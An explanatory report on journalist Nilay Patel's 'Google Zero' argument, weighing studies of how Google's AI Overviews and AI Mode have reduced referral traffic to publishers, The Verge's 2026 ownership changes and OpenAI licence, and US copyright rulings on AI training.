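# Nilay Patel on Generative AI, Google Search and the Future of Web Publishing

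## Who is Nilay Patel, and why does a site like The Verge depend on Google?

Nilay Patel is an American journalist and former lawyer who edits The Verge, a technology news site he co-founded in 2011. He also hosts Decoder, an interview podcast, and co-hosts The Vergecast, a discussion show about technology news. Since generative AI (software that produces text or pictures on request) arrived in search engines, he has been a prominent critic of its effect on websites. He uses the phrase "Google Zero" for the moment when Google Search stops sending visitors to other websites. He also argues that the AI industry misunderstands why the public dislikes its products.

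### From copyright law to The Verge

Patel studied political science at the University of Chicago and then law at the University of Wisconsin, where he graduated in 2006. He traces his decision to study law to Napster, a service that let people share songs without paying. He was in college when the RIAA, the record industry's trade body, sued young downloaders, and he decided to become a copyright lawyer. The Verge (2026) published that account with a November episode of Decoder in which Patel interviewed Mitch Glazier, who was a young RIAA lawyer at the time of the lawsuits and now fights AI companies on behalf of musicians.

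Patel's legal career was short. By 2008 he was writing for Engadget, a gadget news site, where he specialized in explaining legal disputes in everyday language, according to a speaker biography, Silicon Flatirons' *Nilay Patel*. He left in 2011 with several colleagues to start The Verge, where he was the first managing editor and later became editor-in-chief. Under him the site received its first Pulitzer and National Magazine Award nominations, according to another biography, IAPP's *Nilay Patel*.

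Patel expresses many of his views in conversation. Guests on Decoder have included the chief executive of IBM and the founder of the doorbell-camera company Ring. In November 2026 alone, he talked to the head of Grindr, the governor of New Jersey and Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI board members who voted to fire Sam Altman in 2023. The Verge publishes transcripts of these interviews, but they are a slightly awkward record of his views because he often puts a position to a guest as a question and moves on. He is more relaxed on The Vergecast, which The Verge (2026) calls its flagship podcast, where he and David Pierce discuss the week's news every Friday.

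Patel makes his sustained arguments in essays, which he now mostly delivers to a camera. He explained why in a Decoder episode that *Why The Verge's Patel is ranting on his podcast* (Roush, 2026) excerpted in September 2026. Ten years ago, he said, he would have written the same material as columns, but a written column no longer has an impact by itself: "You have to stare at the camera and do it." The Verge then polishes the essay and publishes it as text, with a transcript. Patel still thinks of himself as a writer, though he writes little, and he said he cannot make these pieces as often as he would like. The best known is his April 2026 essay on "software brain", his name for seeing the world as databases that code can control. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to it on his blog as a "written and video essay".

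Moving to video makes sense for Patel, who expects search traffic to disappear, because YouTube has its own audience, while a column on a website needs readers sent to it from elsewhere. Ironically, Google owns YouTube, so the move still leaves him dependent on Google.

### How search pays for a website

Google runs a program called a crawler, which visits public web pages and copies them. Google uses the copies to build an index, a catalogue of which words and subjects appear on which pages. When someone types a query, Google picks pages from the index, ranks them and shows links to them, often alongside advertisements, which earn Google money. If the person clicks one of the ordinary links, the site gets a visitor it did not pay for. Most of the sites Google lists have no contract with it governing this exchange.

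Visits that reach a website through a link on another site, such as a search engine, are called referral traffic. Their value to the site depends on what the visitor does next. Advertisers pay to appear beside the article. A few visitors subscribe. *Why your favorite creator is building an app* (The Verge, 2026) describes a Verge subscription as including unlimited access to the site, subscriber-only newsletters and ad-free podcasts. Others buy a product through a link in a review, and the shop pays a commission. The Verge told viewers in text under its videos that Vox Media, then its parent company, might earn such commissions, and that the commissions did not influence editorial content.

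All of this income depends on people visiting the site. The copying therefore seemed fair for a long time, because Google got pages to search and publishers got readers. A site can block Google's crawler, but a publisher that relies on search would then lose the readers Google sends, so in practice it can hardly refuse.

Patel adds that Google's power over a site extends beyond search results. Google also makes Chrome, the dominant web browser, and dominates the advertising technology that sites use, the software that offers space on a page to advertisers and runs the auction for it. A publisher may therefore depend on Google to be found, displayed and paid. StationLM's *The Vergecast*, an automated episode summary, refers to an antitrust suit that Vox Media filed against Google over advertising technology. Vox Media had also built its own advertising marketplace, Concert, and a system called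 Forte, which uses data the sites collect about their readers to target advertisements.

The other way to rely less on Google is direct traffic, visits by readers who come to a site without going through a search engine or social network. The Verge has been rebuilding itself around these visits. Talking Biz News' *The Verge's Cox is departing* summarises reports by the trade publication Digiday that describe how the site, after years of pursuing search traffic and viral sharing, reorganised its audience team to turn casual visitors into loyal ones. The site also planned a registration wall, which makes visitors sign up before reading, and intended to test it on visitors from sources that bring many people but few subscribers. Patel wrote that the site had met its subscriber goals for 2025 and that 85 percent of subscribers were choosing annual plans. That percentage shows commitment among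 subscribers, but he gave no total there, so it doesn't show how many there are or how much lost advertising revenue they could replace.

### What Google changed for someone asking a question

For most of Google's history, a person searching for headphones to use on a long flight got a page of links. To learn much, they had to open a review, perhaps on The Verge, so Google's search page led readers to the sites that published reviews.

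AI Overviews, which Google introduced in 2024, put an AI-written summary above the links. Our traveller may now see a few recommended headphones, with reasons, before reaching any website, and so has less need to use the links. A search that ends without a click through to a website is called a zero-click search. Such searches existed long before AI for simple facts, such as the time in Tokyo, but an AI Overview can also answer questions that somebody had to test headphones to answer.

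AI Mode, a conversational search built around written answers, followed in 2025. The person can describe the flight, the budget and a dislike of earbuds, then ask for something cheaper. In the older search, each refinement produced a new list of links and another chance for a site to get a visit, but in AI Mode the person can make every refinement without leaving Google.

Google's redesign of May 2026 connected AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google announced it on May 19 at its annual developer conference and called it the biggest change to the search bar in 25 years, according to Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google’s AI search overhaul*. The search box now takes longer and more complicated questions, and AI helps users phrase them, going further than autocomplete. Someone reading an AI Overview can type a follow-up question on the results page and be taken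 to AI Mode. Google had been rolling out this feature since January, and a publisher's head of search told Digiday that it was everywhere by May. Google also promised to release agents in the summer. These programs keep monitoring the web after the user leaves and send alerts, for example when a suitable flat comes up for rent.

| | What the user sees first | What happens with a follow-up question |
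|---|---|---|
| Links only | A ranked list of pages | A new search and a new list |
| AI Overviews (2024) | A written summary above the links | At first, a new search |
| AI Mode (2025) | A written answer in a conversation | Another answer in the same conversation |
| Redesign (May 2026) | A larger box for longer questions, then links, often under a summary | From a summary, the user passes into AI Mode |

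Google did not make AI Mode the default, and many searches still produce no AI Overview. Digiday noted that news is better protected than other subjects, but according to a figure in the same briefing, AI Overviews took over links to articles from the health sections of major news brands 72 percent of the time in the first three months of 2026. A site like The Verge is probably exposed unevenly too, since it publishes breaking news but also reviews and buying advice, which answer the kind of question that a summary handles well.

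Google said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion. It also says that people who use its AI features search more, but this helps publishers only if the extra searches lead to clicks. Google has a reason to keep publishers in business, since search advertising is its main source of revenue and its answers need new pages to draw on. That same month, Patel released a Decoder episode about the conference, which covered Google Zero among other subjects, according to The Verge's *Decoder with Nilay Patel*.

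### Who owns The Verge, and who carries Decoder

Patel has a stake in all this because the trouble he describes in the industry is also his employer's, and during 2026 his interests became harder to follow. Vox Media had owned The Verge from the start. It bought the parent of New York magazine in 2019 for around $105 million and the publisher Group Nine in 2022 for stock, aiming to gain the size to compete with technology companies for attention, according to Axios' *Vox Media sells podcast biz, some publishing brands to James Murdoch's Lupa* (2026). Vox Media still laid off staff repeatedly between December 2024 and January 2026, while it turned to licensing, paywalls and more video and audio to recover revenue lost to declining search traffic, according to AdExchanger's *What Remains Of Vox Media Is Getting Bought By Penske Media Corp* (2026).

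In May 2026 Vox Media announced that it would sell New York magazine, the news site Vox and its podcast network to Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's holding company. The deal did not include The Verge. Vox Media called the podcast network its fastest-growing business. The companies did not disclose the price. Axios put it at around $300 million, and Noveck (2026), in *James Murdoch vows ‘ambitious journalism and agenda-setting conversations’*, cited a New York Times report that it was more than $300 million.

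The media newsletter Status reported, in a passage that Talking Biz News reproduced, that Patel himself had been meeting investors to find a buyer who would be a good steward for the site. Vox Media's chief executive, Jim Bankoff, had written in a memo that the company had no plans to separate the remaining titles. On June 18 Penske Media, which owns Variety, Rolling Stone and Billboard, announced that it had agreed to buy the remaining titles together, including The Verge, Eater and SB Nation, along with Concert and Forte. It placed them in a new subsidiary, PMX, in which the old Vox Media shareholders keep a minority stake. The price is again undisclosed. Penske had invested $100 million in Vox Media in 2023 and already held 20 percent of the company, the largest single stake.

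The new owner, Penske, is also suing Google over AI summaries. Patel therefore works for a company with a claim in court on much the same subject as his warnings that Google is depriving publishers of traffic. He was talking about Google Zero before Penske bought the site, so the purchase cannot explain his view, but readers have good reason to check his account of search traffic against figures from other sources.

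The Verge, now a Penske newsroom, makes Decoder, and a Murdoch company's podcast network carries it. That company, Lupa Systems (2026), completed its purchase on July 8 and runs the magazine, Vox and the podcast network under the Vox Media name. On November 30, 2026, The Verge still credited Decoder as its own production and "part of the Vox Media Podcast Network". Such an arrangement does not require common ownership. In November, for example, the new Vox Media also became the exclusive seller of advertising for The Bulwark, an outside publisher, under a three-year deal (Deck, 2026, *The Bulwark joins Vox Media’s podcast network*). How Penske and Lupa divide Decoder's advertising income is not public.

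### The OpenAI licence

The tie most relevant to Patel's coverage of AI is the partnership that Vox Media and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on May 29, 2024. OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024) lists The Verge among the publications covered. The agreement runs for several years, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024), and lets OpenAI train its models on Vox Media's archive and draw on current articles when ChatGPT answers questions. ChatGPT is supposed to cite and link to the articles it uses in its answers. Vox Media got to use OpenAI's technology for Forte and for a gift-finding tool at The Strategist, New York magazine's shopping site.

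Vox Media presumably got money as well, but nobody has said how much. When The Verge reported on the deal, a spokesperson for its own parent company declined to give its reporter the terms. The same article cited an estimate of $250 million over five years for News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, and $5 million to $10 million for the Financial Times. That range is too wide to support a guess about Vox Media.

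It is unclear whether the licence still covers The Verge. Neither Lupa's announcement of the completed sale nor Penske's announcement mentions it, and the sales divided its parts between the two companies. Penske got Forte along with The Verge, while Lupa got The Strategist and the Vox Media name. The agreement may have ended for the site, or Penske may have taken over a share of it. Ending it would not remove Verge articles from models that OpenAI had already trained on them.

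While Vox Media owned The Verge, the site disclosed the company's connection to OpenAI in its stories. *OpenAI snags another media partnership* (2024), a short post about Hearst's deal with OpenAI, notes in parentheses that Vox Media was also an OpenAI partner. The Verge's *Ethics statement*, as it stood in December 2025, strictly separated its journalists from the parent company's advertising teams. A licence to use the journalists' own articles is a different kind of tie from an advertisement, and readers would want it disclosed whenever OpenAI is the subject. The published notes to Decoder's November 2026 interview with Toner, which dealt with OpenAI's board and the trustworthiness of AI executives, carry no such disclosure, though none was needed if the licence no longer applies to The Verge.

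## Is Google ceasing to send readers to websites, as Patel predicted?

Patel was talking about Google Zero before Google showed AI answers to the general public. Digiday's *WTF is ‘Google Zero’?* dates the term to 2024, which is too late, because Patel wrote in *Google Zero is here* in May of that year that Decoder listeners had heard a lot about it "in the last year or two". PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, puts the first use in May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but gives no source.

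An early date for the idea would fit Patel's explanation of it. In The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search* (2024), he told Google's chief executive that it came from his "own paranoia". Every other big source of visitors to The Verge had grown and then shrunk, leaving only Google. That worry about relying on one company would make sense without AI, but AI Overviews gave Patel a specific reason to expect the traffic to stop.

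### The argument

Patel's argument starts from websites' dependence on Google, which he compares to YouTubers' dependence on YouTube. YouTubers know that YouTube can change its rules, but Google is so pervasive on the web that site owners barely notice they are building on its platform too.

Google can keep traffic for itself by answering questions on its own page. It has a financial incentive to do so, because it can show advertisements to people who stay, and by late 2025 it had extended advertising inside AI Overviews to more devices and countries. Readers who already have an answer have little reason to click, so sites that depend on search traffic lose their income. Patel also raises the concern that if nobody visits websites, people will lose the incentive to put new work on them, and AI systems will have less to summarise.

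Patel's main example in 2024 was HouseFresh, a small site that reviews air purifiers. Its managing editor, Gisele Navarro, had published data showing its search traffic collapse, and Patel concluded that for many small businesses Google Zero had already arrived. But Navarro published her first post months before Google launched AI Overviews across the US, and she blamed Google's rankings for favouring large publishers that were gaming them. HouseFresh is therefore good evidence that a change by Google can ruin a site, but not that AI summaries do.

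### What Pichai told Patel

Patel has put the argument to Pichai on Decoder after each of Google's last three developer conferences. In 2024 Pichai replied that search was "not a zero-sum game", and that links inside AI Overviews got more clicks than the same links would outside them. When Patel raised HouseFresh, Pichai said a restaurant owner with fewer customers shouldn't conclude that people have stopped eating, since a better restaurant may have opened next door.

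The analogy is fair for a single site. Whether it works for publishers as a group depends on totals that Google has and they don't, so Patel asked whether Google would release them. He also asked whether Search Console, the tool that shows site owners their search traffic, would separate clicks on AI Overviews from other clicks. Pichai promised neither, and said that the more Google specifies, the more people design pages to match. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) reports that Search Console has since added an AI report, which includes impressions, the number of times Google shows a page. Impressions alone would not show how many clicks come from AI Overviews, which is what Patel asked about.

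A year later, in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the next AI platform shift*, Patel again asked for public data and again got none. Pichai said that Google was sending people to a wider range of sites, so an individual site might get less traffic, and that in five years Google would still be "sending a lot of traffic out to the web". Patel asked why publishers were so angry if traffic was increasing. He also criticized publishers, saying that "everyone's addicted to Google, and it would be better if they weren't."

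By May 2026 Patel could cite a large publisher, Condé Nast. Its chief executive, Roger Lynch, had told his teams to plan as if search traffic were zero, after three years in which it fell further than the company forecast. Pichai answered that publishers know their own businesses better than he does, according to PPC Land. He added that fewer people now click a result and come straight back to Google, which he took as a sign of better visits. To Search Engine Journal, he seemed to be playing down the problem.

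In 2024 Patel said that Google Zero had come for small businesses, while the larger media companies still thought they could deal with it later. In 2026 he went further, telling The New York Times that "for publishers, Google Zero is already here" (quoted in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*). This could mean that referrals have fallen, that AI caused the fall, or that referrals are heading toward zero. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

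### How far have referrals fallen?

The broadest figures come from Chartbeat, whose analytics software runs on thousands of websites, and appear in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers by Digital Content Next, their trade body. Individual companies have also given figures. "Organic" here means that nobody paid for the link.

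| Who | Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartbeat's network | Page views from Google Search | December 2024 to December 2025 | Down 34% |
| Digital Content Next survey | Google Search referrals, median publisher | Eight weeks in mid-2025, against a year earlier | Down 10% |
| Business Insider | Organic search traffic | April 2022 to April 2025 | Down 55% |
| Ziff Davis | Organic Google referrals | Reported November 2026 | Down about 37% |

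Publisher size seems to explain some of the spread. *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that, over two years, small publishers in Chartbeat's data lost 60 percent of their search referrals, medium ones 47 percent and large ones 22 percent. Large publishers get more than 100,000 page views a day, so The Verge is presumably one of them. A 22 percent loss for large sites over two years is a little hard to reconcile with a 34 percent loss for the whole network in one year. Small sites may weigh heavily in the total, or search traffic may have risen in the earlier year.

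Some widely quoted figures measure search's share of a publisher's traffic, which can fall even if search sends as many readers as before. Organic search supplied almost 44 percent of The New York Times's traffic in April 2022 and 36.5 percent in April 2025. Suppose the paper had 100 visits at the start, 44 from search and 56 from elsewhere. If the 56 stayed the same, search visits must have dropped to about 32, a fall of 27 percent. But if search visits stayed at 44, other visits must have grown to about 77, a rise of 37 percent. The share alone doesn't show which happened. The same is true of Dotdash Meredith, where Google's share of traffic fell from about 60 percent in 2021 to roughly a third.

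Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in August 2025 that click volumes were "relatively stable" and that reports of decline relied on "flawed methodologies". Nobody outside Google has the data to check this. She could be right about the total while publishers lose traffic, because Google also sends clicks to shops, forums and other sites. Referrals to publishers have fallen. Several organisations have measured actual visits to publishers and all found declines, which flawed methodologies are unlikely to explain.

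### How much of the fall did AI cause?

Pew Research Center tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of searches with an AI summary and 15 percent of searches without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of searches with a summary and 16 percent of those without. The summaries may not have caused these differences, because Google chooses which searches get one. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg, for example, might not have clicked anything even without a summary.

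Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoid this problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, an experiment that removed the summaries for randomly chosen users. The 1,065 participants, all Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer, installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension deleted AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. More than 95 percent of people in the two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

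AI Overviews appeared on about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, the control group made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search and the group without summaries made 0.61, so the summaries cut clicks by 38 percent. On searches that would not have had a summary anyway, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. A June revision of the paper put the reduction at 39.8 percent, according to PPC Land. Wang and colleagues (2026), cited in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), also found in an experiment that AI in search reduces referrals without improving the user's experience.

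The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80 percent of them appeared. The highest-ranked site lost the most, about half its clicks, which hurts publishers who spent years trying to rank first.

The experiment also tested several of Google's replies. Pichai and Reid have argued that AI makes people search more, but people with and without AI summaries searched equally often. Google says that the remaining clicks are higher quality, yet Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how quickly they left. Links inside the summaries produced only about 8 percent of all clicks. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. The experiment lasted only two weeks, however, and Google could still be right that search habits change over years.

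The 38 percent applies only to searches with a summary. If the remaining searches produce clicks at the control group's rate, 100 searches would produce about 62 clicks without AI Overviews and about 52.5 with them, a loss of roughly 16 percent. That is less than half the 34 percent drop in Chartbeat's data. The comparison is rough, since the experiment left out phones, and summaries probably appear more often than average on searches that lead to explainers or buying guides. But AI Overviews alone don't seem to account for all the traffic publishers have lost.

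*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how much AI Overviews reduced search visits to Wikipedia. Google launched AI Overviews in the US in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025, so the paper compares search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, from December 2023 to December 2024. After May, the average English article lost about 16 percent of its monthly search visits. The German version lost about 11 percent, even though its main market had no default AI Overviews. The difference between the two trends gives a loss of 5.45 percent from AI Overviews, and a comparison with French articles gives 4.82 percent. Most of the drop in English visits therefore had some other cause, possibly the season.

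Those estimates understate the effect on people who could see the summaries. If the loss had fallen entirely on American readers, who account for only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic, their traffic would have dropped by 12 to 14 percent, close to the 16 percent above. Google had started showing summaries in other countries by late 2024, so the true figure is probably lower. Wikipedia is also an unusual site, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan think ordinary publishers may lose more.

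AI chatbots outside Google also took some of the traffic. Nicolas Padilla and colleagues (2025) compared 2,041 Americans who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023 with people who hadn't yet started. The new users' searching barely changed for about five months, then fell, eventually by 21.7 percent. They stopped typing questions into search engines but kept using them to find particular sites. Small websites lost traffic, while the 500 biggest had no significant loss. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025 in Chartbeat's data, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1 percent of publishers' page views.

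Other losses have no clear explanation. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that click-through rates, which measure how often people click a link when it is shown, fell 41 percent in a year even on searches without an AI Overview. Business Insider's 55 percent decline covers three years, and AI Overviews existed only in the last of them, so the decline may well have begun earlier, as HouseFresh's did. AI Overviews have clearly reduced publishers' readership, but Patel's account is more convincing as a description of dependence on Google, with AI as the latest and probably the largest of several setbacks.

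### Will referrals reach zero?

Some publishers already talk as if Google has stopped. VandeHei, who runs Axios, wrote in July 2026 that Google had "basically stopped" sending people to websites, including his own. But a few lines later he cites a Chartbeat figure showing a 34 percent fall, which leaves about two-thirds of the traffic.

Google seems closer to sending no readers to websites when measured by the share of searches that end without a click. SparkToro, an audience-research company, analysed data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb and put that share at 68 percent of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026. But for news searches, Similarweb's figure was already 56 percent when AI Overviews launched, and nearly 70 percent a year later. The proportion of news searches that led to a click therefore fell by about 30 percent, a heavy loss from an already low starting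 point.

There is some evidence that the trend has levelled off. The search-software company Semrush found that the zero-click rate for search terms with AI Overviews dropped from more than 45 percent in January 2025 to 38 percent in October, and AdExchanger suggested that people may click more as they get used to AI. But the drop may only reflect a change in which searches show AI Overviews. Over the same months, Google began showing them on many more searches for a particular website, which rose from under 1 percent to about 10 percent of the terms with AI Overviews. People who search for a website usually click on it, so adding those searches would lower the zero-click rate even if nobody's behaviour changed.

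AI Overviews in their present form cannot take referrals to zero. If Google put one on every search and each had the effect that Agarwal and Sen measured, clicks would fall by 38 percent from their level without summaries. Getting close to zero would take a different product, most likely AI Mode. The experiment had a third group whose searches all went to AI Mode, and those who kept using it clicked through to publishers much less than the control group. But many uninstalled the extension, or installed another one to get ordinary results back, even though leaving early cost them a bonus. Google would risk annoying a lot of people if it made AI Mode the default now, though habits can change.

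For a business, the rate of decline matters more than the exact end point. If referrals fell by 34 percent every year, only an eighth would remain after five years, and a site that depends on search would have closed well before then. This is why the media analyst Brian Morrissey can call Google Zero a "rhetorical stretch" and still tell his podcast audience that it is an important scenario for publishers to plan around. Both views seem about right. In 2026, "already here" is true of some small sites but wrong for publishers in general. Budgeting for zero is still sensible, because a publisher that does so and gets half its old traffic has lost little.

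The risk also depends on how a site gets its readers. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, calls the change a catastrophe for publishers but says it has escaped because it never relied much on search.

### What The Verge did about it

Patel told Pichai in 2025 that if he were founding The Verge now, he would start a TikTok channel, perhaps a YouTube channel, and "definitely not start a website with the dependencies we have". The Verge has tried to reduce those dependencies with subscriptions, newsletters and a homepage that people visit out of habit.

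The Verge has reorganised its audience team over about two years, Guaglione (2026) reported in October in *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero*. The team used to consist of generalists who each did some social media and some search. Esther Cohen, the director of audience and subscriptions, said it now has specialists. One works on newsletters, first to attract readers and then to move them towards subscribing. Two others look after platforms and community. An analyst sits close to the editors and studies what anonymous visitors, registered users and subscribers each read, and which headlines work.

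Once a search visitor signs up for a newsletter, The Verge can reach that person again without Google. But newsletters don't easily reach new people, and search has been a main source of new sign-ups, so a decline in casual visitors eventually limits the number of loyal readers.

Patel says The Verge met its subscriber goals for 2025, but that doesn't show whether direct traffic is making up for lost search visits. To show that, The Verge would have to publish the number of direct visits over several years. The direct share of all traffic would not be enough because, as with The New York Times, that share rises when search visits fall, even if direct visits don't increase.

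## What does Patel say about copyright and AI companies' use of other people's work?

A publisher that loses readers to AI answers might at least hope to be paid by the companies that used its articles. In the US, whether they owe anything depends largely on copyright, which is the reason Patel went to law school. He discussed it in February 2024 with Sarah Jeong, The Verge's features editor and, like him, a former lawyer, in the Decoder episode *How AI copyright lawsuits could make the whole industry go extinct*. The New York Times had sued OpenAI less than two months earlier.

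### Is fair use a coin toss?

To train a language model, a company copies an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well. Copying protected work normally requires permission, but AI companies mostly argue that their copying is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges decide case by case, using four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act without specifying how much each should count.

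| Factor | What a judge asks | In a case about training on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Is it commercial, and does it do something new with the work? | The AI company sells a product, but a chatbot does many things a newspaper doesn't |
| Nature of the work | Is it creative or mostly factual? | Nobody owns the facts in an article, but the paper owns the wording |
| Amount used | How much did the copier take? | Usually whole articles, though users may never see them |
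| Effect on the market | Does the use replace the original or reduce its value? | It depends on whether people use the chatbot instead of the paper |

Patel thought nobody could know how such a case would end. He called fair use "vibes based" and a ruling a "coin toss", according to *Decoder podcast*, a critical post on Illusion of More by David Newhoff, who writes about copyright from the creators' side. Patel said the second fair use factor was "whatever the judge thinks it is" and might depend on whether the judge liked the Times that day. Jeong put that factor in the middle, because the Times's articles mix facts with protected wording, and expected the fourth factor to count against AI companies.

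She also compared the lawsuits to the one against Napster, which she called an "extinction level event". The damages available under US law make this comparison more plausible. The owner of a registered work can claim between $750 and $30,000 for it without proving loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If a company infringed 7 million books and all of them qualified, it would owe between $5.25 billion and about $1 trillion. AI trade groups used the same argument in 2025, after a judge let authors bring a class action against Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. They warned that up to 7 million claimants could ruin the whole industry, according to *Copyright class actions could financially ruin AI industry, trade groups say*.

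Newhoff accuses both hosts of treating fair use as whimsical and copyright as a barrier to innovation. He correctly points out two mistakes. Patel said that Napster's case went to the Supreme Court, but the important ruling came from an appeals court in 2001. Jeong cited the Supreme Court's Warhol decision as evidence about market harm, but the court had considered only the first fair use factor. Newhoff also argues that a good lawyer can estimate the odds that a use is fair by comparing the facts with earlier cases in the same part of the country.

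Later events give each of them some support. Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in a dispute between Thomson Reuters and a start-up called ROSS, decided in 2023 that ROSS's training might be fair use and in 2025 that it wasn't. He called the issues hard, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026). Patel had reason to distrust forecasts, since even the judge changed his position.

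But the appeals court in that case, the Third Circuit, seems to have followed the facts fairly closely. In April 2026 it found that UpCodes, a website of building codes, had probably made fair use of industry standards it copied word for word, partly because their owner hadn't proved that UpCodes was taking its market. *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, an analysis of the hearing by the law firm Sterne Kessler, suggested that Thomson Reuters was better placed to show such harm. Thomson Reuters went on to win. Patel was right that these cases are hard to predict, but "coin toss" was an exaggeration.

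Newhoff's complaint about hostility to copyright fits Jeong better than Patel. Jeong said the law had changed after Napster "in a way that was not great". The Patel remarks that Newhoff quotes are about how courts behave. Patel does not say in them whether training infringes copyright or is fair use, and he treated the question as open. Others have taken a side, including EFF, a digital rights group that thinks AI developers have the better argument.

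### What have the courts decided since?

The first major rulings on generative AI came in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because it used them for a very different purpose. Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library, which Alsup held was not fair use. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books, so he left that question open.

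Days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. The journalism magazine CJR (2025) called the month a bad one for publishers, but Chhabria's reasoning was better for them than the result. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing work. These authors lost because they made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence of that harm, so plaintiffs with better evidence could still win. The two judges disagreed about the fourth factor.

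Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement sets no precedent on training. Anthropic paid because of how it got the books, and Alsup had found nothing wrong with buying printed copies and scanning them. The sum was huge for a copyright case, but Anthropic survived it, so the trade groups' warning of ruin proved wrong in the case that prompted it.

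In September 2026 the Third Circuit decided the ROSS case, the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short "headnotes" on the points of law in court opinions. To build a rival, ROSS had contractors turn thousands of headnotes into questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with passages from real opinions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were original enough for copyright protection, and that ROSS's use was not fair use because ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

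The ROSS tool only returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing new, so the decision doesn't settle how the court would treat a chatbot. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

No court has yet settled the matter for news. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Patel said in 2024 that it could go either way, which is still a fair description of the Times's case.

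### What happened when an AI company used Patel's name?

Patel took a much firmer line in March 2026, when the dispute was about the use of his own name. In August 2025, Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, had launched Expert Review, a feature that generated suggestions on a user's writing and presented them as inspired by well-known people, including Stephen King, Carl Sagan, the journalist Julia Angwin and Patel. The company had not asked Patel, and it put check marks beside the names. The Verge found that the feature also listed several other members of The Verge's staff as experts, according to AInauten's *One of Grammarly's 'experts' is suing the company*. Superhuman switched Expert Review off on March 11, and Angwin filed a class action.

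Patel explained in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that Decoder had already booked Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, for a general conversation about AI. Patel told him, "You do not have our permission to use our names to do this." According to *Sloppelgängers*, a newsletter article about the interview, Patel asked three times how much Superhuman should pay him for using his name. Mehrotra replied that people deserve attribution when others use their work.

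That was a poor answer, because a credit normally tells readers where something came from, and these credits used Patel's reputation to support advice he had never given. Mehrotra apologised and called Expert Review a bad feature. He also called the claims in the class action baseless and said Superhuman had removed the feature because it wasn't popular, according to Particle's *Grammarly CEO Defends Scrapped 'Expert Review' as Attribution, Not Impersonation*. Mehrotra, a former chief product officer of YouTube, proposed a replacement that experts could choose to join for pay, which The Human2AI, summarising a Nieman Lab article, described as a "YouTube model".

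Copyright would not have helped Patel much here, since it protects what he writes but not his name or general style. Angwin's suit relies instead on laws against using someone's identity commercially without permission, under which a company can be liable even if it never copied a sentence. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, not to these, so the main issue is consent, though a company may still claim free speech. A model that learned from Patel's columns but never mentioned him would raise only the copyright question.

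The two rights can also have different owners. An employer usually owns the copyright in what its staff write, which is how Vox Media could license The Verge's articles to OpenAI, but an employer doesn't usually own the rights to its staff's names. Patel's anger at Superhuman therefore shows that he wants AI companies to get consent before using people's identities, but not whether he thinks training infringes copyright.

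### Can publishers keep their work out of Google's answers?

A model is trained before anyone asks a question, and a single article may have little effect on the finished model. For an AI Overview, however, Google fetches relevant pages when someone searches, and the model writes an answer from them, a process called grounding. A headphone review on The Verge could supply most of the advice in an AI Overview even if Google had never trained a model on it.

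Publishers should have a stronger case on the fourth fair use factor because a grounded answer can replace a visit to the page. But copyright doesn't protect facts, and a summary in new words may copy little protected material. Bartz, Kadrey and ROSS did not involve search summaries, so they are only a limited guide for publishers.

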